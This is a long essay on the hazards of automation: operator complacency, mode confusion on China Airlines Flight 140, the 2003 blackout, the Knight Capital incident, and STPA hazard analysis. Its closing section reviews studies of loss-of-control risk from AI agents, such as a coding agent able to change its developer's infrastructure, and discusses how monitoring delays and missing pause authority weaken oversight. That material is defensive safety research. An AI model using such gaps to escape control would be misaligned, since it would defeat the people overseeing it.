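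Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. Bainbridge points out that the judgement of when and how much to correct fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may become inexperienced again. Such an operator could cause the kind of oscillation seen in the cooling plant with the late sensor.

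Knowledge of the plant also fades if people seldom use it, and classroom teaching does not replace practice. An operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Some operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this sense. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system in seconds does not have time to do so.

Monitoring the automation is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. And if engineers chose the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, so Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given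 an impossible task."

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the greatest investment in training. She also suspected that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. Her suggestions include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers dismiss that idea. They also include automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and simple, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight.

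"Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, warns that automation that works well can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks wrong until the controller reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor themselves for unusual movements and to fail obviously. The automation on the A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994 did not monitor itself in this way or make its failure obvious.

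### Modes, and Flight 140

Cockpit automation runs in modes, each with its own rules for what the aircraft should do, so the same push on a control can have different effects depending on the mode. Mode confusion can be simple, as when Michael Adams probably misread a display in the X-15. In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots using surveys and simulators, described a harder version. Unlike a simple device, whose mode changes only when the user changes it, an airliner's automation could also change mode when it reached a chosen altitude or a safety limit, or because the other pilot had pressed something. Pilots managed well on routine flights, but in rare situations many found they did not know which mode was active or what it would do next.

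China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya in Japan on the evening of 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. At 20:14:05, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which a pilot uses to abandon a landing and climb away. The aircraft was at about 1,070 feet. The engines increased thrust and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode and descend to the normal approach path. Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, the crew engaged both autopilots, which also went into go-around mode. The cockpit recording does not make clear why they did this.

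The first officer pushed his control column forward to lower the nose, which moved the elevators, the hinged rear parts of the tail. The autopilot, however, was tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser to raise the nose and make the aircraft climb. In 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, notes that the stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, so the elevators could not counteract it for long.

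A simplified equation shows why the conflict stayed hidden. Let s be the stabiliser's nose-up effect and e the elevators' nose-down effect. Suppose that the autopilot aims for a climb rate c and adjusts the stabiliser in proportion to the shortfall, while the pilot holds a steady descent at rate g. Then

ds/dt = k(c + g)

where k is a positive constant. As long as the pilot succeeds, the shortfall never gets smaller, so s keeps growing and e has to grow with it. The aircraft descends normally the whole time. In the cooling plant, the two corrections pursued the same target and added up to an overshoot. Here they pursued different targets and cancelled out, until one of them reached its limit.

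The crew had few ways to notice the stabiliser moving. The trim wheels and indicators that showed its position were outside the pilots' forward view, and it was dark. The sound that normally played when the stabiliser moved was off because the autopilot was engaged. The first officer pressed the trim switch on his column to relieve the force, but it did nothing while the autopilot was on.

As the aircraft slowed during its descent, another automatic function detected an approaching stall and increased thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust also lifts the nose. At about 510 feet, the captain took over and pushed the column almost fully forward. He pulled the throttles back, but the nose kept rising, and nine seconds after taking over he decided to go around. The added thrust sent the aircraft into a steep climb, and its nose eventually reached about 53 degrees up.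 It stalled at around 1,730 feet and crashed beside the runway. Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

The captain had twice reminded the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but they did not understand how the mode would respond to a pilot's push or how to leave it. Selecting another mode would normally cancel go-around, but selecting land mode, the natural choice for a pilot trying to land, would not. A push of more than 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in land or go-around. Airbus had designed the override in those two modes to let a pilot overcome a malfunctioning autopilot, and had assumed that nobody would keep pushing for long. The flight manual contained a caution about this hazard.

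About half of the twelve causes listed by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concern, wholly or partly, the design, the manual or a modification that China Airlines had not yet installed. The list is more balanced than the FAA's description, which says the investigators focused mainly on crew errors. The commission also thought that training could only partly prepare crews for such situations, because stress narrows a person's thinking, and it asked for a review of the design.

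The China Airlines crash was a clearer emergent failure than Three Mile Island, since investigators did not name a broken part among the causes. It was still foreseeable, because crews of A300s and closely related A310s had worked against their autopilots in the same way in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the last case, near Moscow, the aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees and climbed and dived four times before the crew recovered it. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot pushed the control column hard enough. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to wait until the flight computers needed repair before installing it. The airline finished the work by 7 September 1994, less than five months after the crash.

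### Missed failures and lost practice

Accidents show that operators sometimes miss what their automation is doing, but not how often. Laboratory experiments can measure this, because the experimenter decides when the automation fails. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were substantially worse than the others at catching missed faults. Everyone did well when they had only the gauges to watch.

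An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes a 24-person experiment with the same tasks. The experimenters programmed 16 faults into every ten minutes, and the automation caught either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of them. After the first 40 minutes, people caught over 80% of the faults it missed when its reliability alternated between these levels, but far fewer when its reliability was constant. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the others.

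The seemingly sensible choice to pay less attention to a reliable machine when there is other work to do does not fully explain the result, because people whose automation always missed 7 faults in 16 did no better than those whose automation always missed 2. Whether the automation's reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was. Total scores can also hide the problem. If the automation catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches none of the others, the pair still score 87.5%, and their weakness becomes obvious only when the automation stops.

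The participants had only brief practice on a desktop simulator where faults were far more frequent than in any real cockpit, so their detection rates do not apply directly to airline crews. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the effect in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it. The safety driver in Tempe in 2018 also had to watch automation that rarely needed help.

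Loss of skill takes longer to study. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant drop in performance when people returned to doing a task by hand after ten minutes of automation. Ten minutes is too short to reveal much about Bainbridge's concern, which was about months or years without practice. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), Vu, Haase and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and identified skill decay as one of automation's main effects on people. They also cautioned that much of this research concerns physical control, often in emergencies, and may not carry over to other work.

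One of the few measurements involving a learned system comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. It compares examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

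The doctors were experienced, so a real decline would be worrying. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed between the two periods. The study also cannot distinguish lost skill from reduced attention, because doctors used to prompts may search less carefully without them. A trial could randomly assign doctors to several months with or without the software, then test them all unaided. If the software group recovered within a few examinations, reduced attention would be the more likely explanation.

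## New software on old systems: the 2003 blackout and Knight Capital

On 14 August 2003, grid operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped receiving alarms in the early afternoon and did not realise it for well over an hour. A blackout that began in their area spread to about 50 million people. In 2012, the share broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software update activated old code the firm no longer used. Neither case involved a learned controller, but official inquiries documented in detail how the software, the staff and the older systems affected one another.

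### An afternoon without alarms

When a transmission line goes out of service, its power shifts at once to other lines. The industry's rules required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any one line or generator, and gave them 30 minutes after a loss to restore that margin. FirstEnergy's operators relied on a control computer, installed in 1995, that collected measurements and sounded an alarm when something changed. The Midwest ISO (MISO), the regional coordinator, was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and 36 other areas, using newer tools that it was still developing.

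One of these tools was a state estimator, a program that fits incoming measurements to a model of the grid to calculate the voltages and flows. A second program uses the result to test what would happen if each line failed. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) describes how MISO lost both. At about 12:15 the estimator gave a bad result because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran it every five minutes, corrected the model and got a good result, then forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. MISO staff noticed this at about 14:40, but by then a tree had put another line out of service, and the model did not reflect that either. The tools were not fully working again until 16:04. Losing the second line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's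 grid and mattered only because the missing data on it stopped the estimator from working.

FirstEnergy received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 14:41 and the backup server at 14:54. Each failure automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not check with the control room, and nobody there told them about the missing alarms until 15:42. One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, though he may have added the entry later.

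The rest of FirstEnergy's computer system kept sending accurate data to MISO and to a neighbouring company, American Electric Power (AEP). At 14:32 AEP phoned to ask about a shared line that had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP dismissed its own correct record as a "fluke".

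Whether the operator was right to trust the silence depends on how often an alarm system fails unnoticed. Suppose that AEP's call made it 90% likely that the line had tripped, and that a working alarm always reports a trip. If q is the chance that the alarm system is dead, then

P(trip | silence) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1)

If q is one in a thousand, the answer is about 1%, and the operator can reasonably dismiss the call. If q is one in twenty, the answer is 31%, and he should check the readings from the line himself. One FirstEnergy employee told investigators that alarm failures were not unusual, which makes the lower value of q hard to defend. The company could have set up its system to report when its own alarms failed, but had not. Bainbridge had raised the same problem twenty years earlier.

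### Trees and relays

Four 345-kilovolt lines failed in the hour before the blackout spread beyond Ohio.

| Time | Line | Load, % of emergency rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44 | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88 | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93 | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | about 120 | Relay responded to overload as if it were a fault |

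The first three lines to hit trees were all within their ratings, although people often say they were overloaded. Lines sag as they heat up, which probably contributed, but the Task Force blamed overgrown trees. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, as was common in the industry, and a crew was working three spans away when the second line hit a tree. A study for the investigation found that the company's tree-trimming practices were about average and that average practice was not good enough. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the industry's rules, had no standard for trees.

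The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, within the half hour that the rules allowed for a response. As the main lines failed, power moved to smaller 138-kilovolt lines, and sixteen of those eventually failed too. That pushed more load back onto the Sammis-Star line.

A protective relay on that line measured the voltage V and current I and calculated their ratio, the apparent impedance:

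Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so their ratio, Z, drops sharply. If Z stays below the relay's setting, the relay disconnects the line. This relay had several settings, called zones. Zone 3 covers faults well beyond the far end of the line, in case the equipment there fails to clear them. It waits a second or two for that equipment to act, but it responds to higher values of Z than the other zones do.

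A heavy overload also lowers Z, though less than a short circuit does. Investigators calculated that the voltage at one end of Sammis-Star had fallen to 90.8% of normal while the current was at 120% of the line's rating. Z was therefore about 0.908/1.20, or 76%, of its value at normal voltage and rated current. That was low enough for zone 3 to disconnect the line, although there was no short circuit. The Task Force wrote that the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

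Until then, operators could have prevented the wider blackout. The investigators' modelling indicates that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have kept the line in service. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing this, and its operators did not try it by hand. FirstEnergy also used a higher emergency limit for the line than its neighbours did, 1,310 megavolt-amperes rather than 1,076.

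After the Sammis-Star line failed, the failures followed one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Each disconnection moved power to other lines, which raised their current and lowered the voltage, so the relays there measured a lower impedance and disconnected more lines. Another thirteen major lines went out this way in under five minutes. Between 16:10:36 and 16:13, the failure spread across much of the Northeast and Ontario. The blackout affected 61,800 megawatts of demand, and more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

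The Task Force concluded that these relays greatly accelerated and expanded the blackout but did not cause it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have lasted another 15 minutes to an hour, possibly long enough for operators to recognise the problem and cut demand. One smaller line did carry 160% to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. But FirstEnergy's operators had already missed an hour of warnings, so extra time would have helped only if they had used it better.

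Protective equipment also stopped the spread. Once relays had separated the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid, areas to the south and west mostly kept their power, and automatic cuts in demand helped keep most of New England supplied. Removing the protection would therefore have created other dangers. It is harder to choose settings that distinguish a fault from an overload, and to coordinate them across companies. Protective disconnections also contributed to the Iberian blackout of 2025, though there the voltage was too high.

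### The flag that woke old code

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took in customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

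The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code for it. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg was dormant code, but a suitable order could still activate it. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously activated Power Peg. "Yes" was now supposed to mean the new programme.

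Power Peg had also broken while nobody was using it. It had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped once the order was full. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code, and nobody retested Power Peg.

Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check. The old code had been harmless for years, and flagged orders were harmless on servers with the new code, but it was dangerous to send a flagged order to the missed server, which still had the old code.

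At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began e-mailing staff messages that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, though anyone who did might have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

When trading began, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

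In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares short, so it owed shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

### Signals, fallbacks and repairs

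Both companies had information that could have revealed the problem, but it did not reach the right people or software. FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that the servers had failed, but the control room did not. Several paper charts in the control room had gone flat because the pens kept drawing the last reading they had received, and there is no sign that any operator reported it. At Knight, one part of the order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. Methods such as STPA look for these gaps by examining the feedback between components. Checking only whether each component stores correct data would miss them.

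The flag and the relay reading both caused trouble because their meaning had changed. Knight deliberately gave its flag a new meaning, but one server still followed the old one. The relay reading's meaning changed without anyone intending it. Low impedance usually indicated a fault, but on a grid that had lost its main lines it could also indicate heavy demand. This resembles distribution shift, although engineers had chosen the relay's settings instead of training it.

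Some of the fallbacks also made things worse. When FirstEnergy's main server failed, the system automatically moved its programs to the backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Knight similarly removed its new code and returned to software that had worked before, which is often a sensible precaution after a bad update. But the incoming orders had changed, and the old software could no longer handle them safely.

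Because they misunderstood the problem, people also spent time on remedies that could not work. At 15:35 AEP asked another regional coordinator, PJM, to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Neither knew that the Hanna-Juniper line had failed three minutes earlier. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so operators stopped to confirm the figure, and Star-South Canton failed before they finished. Investigators later found that the cut would have done little anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

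Even with a correct diagnosis, the operators could still have faced a hard choice. Only a complete restart of FirstEnergy's control system would have restored the alarms, as it did early the next morning. After 15:42 the IT staff discussed a restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid already seemed precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart. That was reasonable given what they knew.

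Neither case was a purely emergent failure. FirstEnergy's alarm program broke, and Knight's technician missed a server, an error the SEC thought a simple second check could have caught. The way the parts interacted explains why the damage was so large and why Knight's own reviews missed the danger. In 2011 Knight's staff listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, test data left in another system after a weekend exercise cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not examine how it would stop bad orders from other sources.

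### What the inquiries changed

NERC's reliability standards were voluntary in 2003. The Task Force's main recommendation was to make them mandatory, with substantial penalties. The US Congress provided for this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first enforceable standards took effect in 2007.

In February 2004 NERC gave FirstEnergy until 30 June to correct its failings. Among other things, the company had to be able to cut demand around Cleveland and Akron by 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an instruction. NERC also told its regional councils to review the use of automatic demand cuts when voltage falls. MISO finished its state estimator and put it into full operation. The Task Force wanted legal protection for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines, since fear of lawsuits might make them hesitate.

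Since 2011, the SEC had required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under this rule. The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, limited its financial exposure and responded to incidents. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to review their own controls in light of the order.

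One control the SEC found missing was a comparison of the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. This would have been a runtime guard, a simpler mechanism that watches a controller in operation and overrides it near a safety limit. If Knight had set it to halt the router whenever child orders exceeded what customers had asked for, it could have stopped the trading before anyone knew about the eighth server.

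## Safety analysed as a control problem, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP, a model that treats accidents as problems of control. Most methods for finding hazards begin with a part that breaks, but engineers who use STPA, the method she built on STAMP, look for ways a system could leave its safe limits even if every part works. Researchers have recently begun to apply both to AI systems.

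### Methods that start from broken parts

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, then work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. In fault tree analysis, they start from a harmful event, such as chilled water that is too warm, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

A fault tree can also give the probability of a failure. Suppose a plant has two chillers, either of which can carry the whole load, and each is out of service on one day in 100. If they fail independently, both are out on one day in 10,000. If the single pump they share fails on one day in 2,000, the chance of warm water is roughly 0.0001 + 0.0005, or six days in 10,000. Most of that risk comes from the pump, so adding a second pump would reduce it more than adding a third chiller.

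The calculation leaves out the case where the chillers and the pump all work but a controller requests water at 50°F. An analyst could add this case to the tree, but the procedure doesn't prompt it, and maintenance records don't give its probability. HAZOP, a hazard and operability study, comes closer to finding this case because teams apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each point in a process. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, reviewed FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP alongside STPA for nuclear plant control systems. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered the same three methods for an AI coding agent but chose not to use them, because FMEA and fault trees trace harm to failing parts, fault trees also assume an identifiable trigger, and HAZOP assumes a process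 with a clear design intent.

Nuclear engineers guard against hidden flaws with design diversity, in which two systems do the same job in different ways so that one flaw should not disable both. The airline captain Shem Malmquist described a weakness of this approach at a panel of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He says in the NRC's *Hazard Analysis for Nuclear Automation* (2022) that the problem on the Boeing 737 MAX was in the requirements, which all the designs shared.

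### What STAMP changes

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a set of constraints, conditions that must always hold, such as "the water stays below 45°F by day". Controllers enforce these constraints. Leveson uses "controller" broadly, to include thermostats, operators, companies and regulators. Each controller sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. Each also has a process model, its working picture of whatever it controls. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to enforce a constraint, often because a process model no longer matches the process.

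On China Airlines Flight 140, for example, the pilots' mental model of the A300 did not include how go-around mode would respond if they pushed the control column. Higher in the control structure, Airbus had classed its software change for that mode as "recommended". A STAMP analysis uses the same concepts to describe the pilots' action and Airbus's decision.

That breadth is also a weakness. Almost any accident can be described afterwards as inadequate control, since harm nearly always means that somebody or something failed to prevent it. STAMP's success at explaining past accidents is therefore weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence would be its users finding hazards in advance that others missed.

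### STPA on a cooling plant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has four steps. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could produce each one. An invented cooling plant, similar to real plants where learned controllers have been tried, shows how the steps fit together.

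A learned controller sends the plant a temperature setpoint every five minutes and retrains each night on the day's records. A 20-year-old logic controller, a small industrial computer, starts and stops pumps and chillers to meet the setpoint. An operator can override the setpoint by typing in another, which the logic controller follows until the operator releases it.

The losses are damaged servers in the building's data rooms and a damaged chiller. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. This plant has three:

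- The supply water is above 45°F by day, when the load is high. At night up to 50°F is acceptable.
- Water inside a chiller is close to freezing.
- A chiller restarts before its motor has cooled.

The operator is at the top of the control structure and can override the setpoint, release the override or switch the learned controller off. The learned controller can issue only one command, a setpoint between 40°F and 50°F. Below both of them, the logic controller commands the machines. Thermometers and status switches send their readings to the logic controller, which passes the water temperature and the list of running chillers up to the learned controller and the operator's screen. The screen also shows the setpoint in force, but the learned controller does not receive it. When engineers installed the logic controller, its setpoints came from a timetable, which required no feedback.

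The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The controller might not give it when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late.

| Controller | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Not given | Sends no lower setpoint when the daytime load arrives | Water too warm |
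| Learned controller | Given when harmful | Sends 50°F by day while the water already matches its setpoint | Water too warm |
| Learned controller | Wrong time | Lowers the setpoint again before the water has responded to the last change | Water near freezing |
| Logic controller | Wrong order | Starts a chiller before its pump is moving water | Water near freezing |
| Logic controller | Given when harmful | Starts a chiller whose motor is still hot | Early restart |
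| Logic controller | Wrong duration | Keeps applying a night setpoint after the day has begun | Water too warm |
| Operator | Not given | Does not override while the water is too warm | Water too warm |
| Operator | Wrong time | Releases an override while the learned controller is asking for 50°F | Water too warm |
| Operator | Wrong duration | Leaves a low override in place at night, so that a lightly loaded chiller keeps stopping and starting | Early restart |

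Each entry includes the circumstances, because few commands are dangerous in themselves. Starting a chiller, for example, is routine unless its motor is hot or its pump is off.

### An override that looks like a cold plant

If an operator releases an override while the learned controller is commanding 50°F water, the analyst has to explain why the controller would command water that warm in the daytime.

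Suppose that the learned controller sends 45°F on a hot Monday. The data rooms feel warm, so the operator overrides the setpoint to 42°F and leaves it there. The logic controller obeys and the water settles at 42°F. The learned controller receives no notice of the override, so its records show a request for 45°F and a result of 42°F. Let it fit the simplest possible model,

T = s + b

where s is the setpoint it sent, T is the water temperature and b is a correction it learns from the latest day. On Monday night it learns that b = 42 − 45 = −3. On Tuesday it therefore sends 48°F in order to get 45°F. The override is still on, the water stays at 42°F, and that night b becomes −6. With this target and this override, the setpoint on each day follows from the one before:

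s(n+1) = 45 − (42 − s(n)) = s(n) + 3

The request climbs by three degrees a night until it reaches the 50°F cap on Wednesday. The water temperature does not change, so no alarm sounds and the operator has nothing to notice. When the operator releases the override on Wednesday afternoon, the logic controller applies the waiting request, and the water warms to five degrees above the limit. The learned controller's model still predicts 44°F, so it keeps requesting 50°F until it retrains or the fallback trips. The operator sees the water warming and reasonably overrides again, which can produce another day of misleading records.

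A real learned controller would use more inputs and a longer history, so the error would probably build up more slowly, but the mechanism is old. Engineers call it windup when a conventional controller keeps accumulating a correction that something else is blocking, and the stabiliser on Flight 140 moved towards its limit for a similar reason. The usual remedy also works here. The logic controller should report the setpoint in force, and the learned controller should exclude from its training any period when that setpoint differs from the one it requested. This requirement applies to the connection between the two machines, so an engineer testing either one alone would have no reason to write it.

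### A silence that looks like a steady command

The gap is different when the logic controller keeps applying a night setpoint. At 5 a.m. the learned controller sends a setpoint of 50°F, which is fine at that hour, but then its server restarts and it sends nothing more. The logic controller's designers made it hold each setpoint until the next one arrived, because the old timetable sent only two a day.

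The daytime load begins at eight, and the water stays at 50°F. The high-temperature alarm stays silent because it compares the water with the setpoint, and the two match. The operator waits, because the screen shows the same match and months of experience have shown that the learned controller's odd-looking figures usually save energy. The operators at FirstEnergy in 2003 similarly took the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well.

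An FMEA would probably include the lost link, but the effect it listed, "holds last setpoint", would look harmless to anyone who remembered the timetable. The STPA scenario adds how the held setpoint affects the people and equipment that use it now. It leads to two requirements: each setpoint should expire after, say, 15 minutes and be replaced by a default of 44°F, and the alarm should compare the water temperature with a fixed limit. The sudden drop in setpoint from 50°F to 44°F might make several chillers start together, so the analyst has to take the new fallback through the same four steps.

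### Comparisons with older methods

STPA's developers claim that it finds the causes older methods find, and more. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, compared several methods, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, on digital control systems for nuclear plants. According to STPA's developers, analysts applied the methods to the same design without knowing about an event that had already happened at the plant, and only the STPA analysis found the scenario behind it. EPRI itself concluded that no single method was adequate for digital hazards.

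Hiding the event from the analysts strengthened the design, because they could not work backwards from a known answer. But a single event is a small sample, and if different people apply each method, such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the analyst's skill.

Other comparisons also favour STPA but have their own weaknesses. Japan's space agency tried it on an unmanned spacecraft and found everything in the existing fault tree analysis, plus additional hazards. At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, analysts used it on a backup cooling system for the refuelling pool. They found all the hazard scenarios that earlier teams had needed several techniques, including FMEA and human reliability analysis, to find. The US missile defence system had already gone through standard hazard analyses when two people spent three months on STPA, and the flaws they found delayed deployment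 by six months. However, a second look with any method might have found something. To credit STPA with the difference, an experimenter would have to give a comparable team the same three months with an older method.

The NRC wanted to know whether its own staff could use STPA to review designs. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes six seminars and four workshops attended by 59 people, from summer hires to engineers with more than 20 years of experience. The participants found real flaws in the design, requirements and architecture of control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas helped to develop STPA and ran the project, and much of his evidence comes from exercises and opinion surveys, so the project provides clearer evidence that staff can learn the method than of how much it outperforms others.

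At the 2022 panel, the NRC asked whether hazard analysis could be as effective as design diversity for reactor protection systems. Matt Gibson of EPRI and Mark Vernacchia of General Motors both gave a qualified yes. Gibson said that few good experiments supported diversity either. Vernacchia described his company's electronic throttle. A second throttle would have been another part that could fail, so the company used a separate watchdog processor, a kind of runtime guard. The watchdog compares the requested throttle position with the commanded one and returns the engine to idle if they differ by more than a set tolerance. Vernacchia said that millions of vehicles had used this arrangement.

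### Applications to AI systems

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software and infrastructure. They reconstructed the control structure from published safety frameworks, regulations and similar documents, and assumed the company already had monitoring, human code review and restricted access.

Carlucci and colleagues began with a related method, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which treats a written description of a system as a design to check for gaps. It produced about 50 items. The documents named no person or body to carry out four important actions, including pausing or restricting an AI system and reporting incidents. They also named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. Where Carlucci and colleagues could not tell from public evidence whether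 a control worked, they turned the question into a proposed disclosure.

Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues found that a valid intervention can fail because it comes too late. A monitoring delay of 30 minutes, for example, may be too long for an agent that acts quickly, much as the late sensor in the cooling plant made reasonable corrections harmful. They used a third method, FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), to examine how everyday variations in work can combine. The results suggested that ordinary shortcuts could gradually make safeguards less independent. The researchers had no operational data and present their results as illustrations, so a gap in their model may be a control that companies have not published.

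*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find AI-specific causes in each part of a control loop, such as the controller's process model, the sensors and the delays. It applies them to an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. The framework covers a simple loop and does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, or systems in which a person and an AI system act jointly as the controller. The second gap matters for the cooling plant, where the worst scenario arises because the operator and the learned controller share one setpoint.

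An interaction failure-mode table starts from the messages between a person and a machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, drew the two sides' decisions as two linked loops and listed what could go wrong at each point of contact. Their example is a hypothetical AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The recommendation might change too often, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand.

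Larwood and colleagues then traced the effects back to possible causes and forward to consequences. Data at the edge of what the system was designed for could degrade its performance, and small changes in the input could make the recommended sequence change often. After several incomprehensible recommendations, one controller might ignore the system altogether, while another might follow it without understanding it. The proposed remedies include training and watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept recommendations. A table of this kind is easier to fill in than a full STPA, but it is built from the contacts already in the diagram. The cooling plant lacks the crucial message about the override, so the table might have no row for it.

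All three papers demonstrate a method, but none reports a test of its findings on a working system. A useful test would record the list of scenarios before deployment, then count how many of the later incidents were on it.

### Judgement, numbers and the learned model

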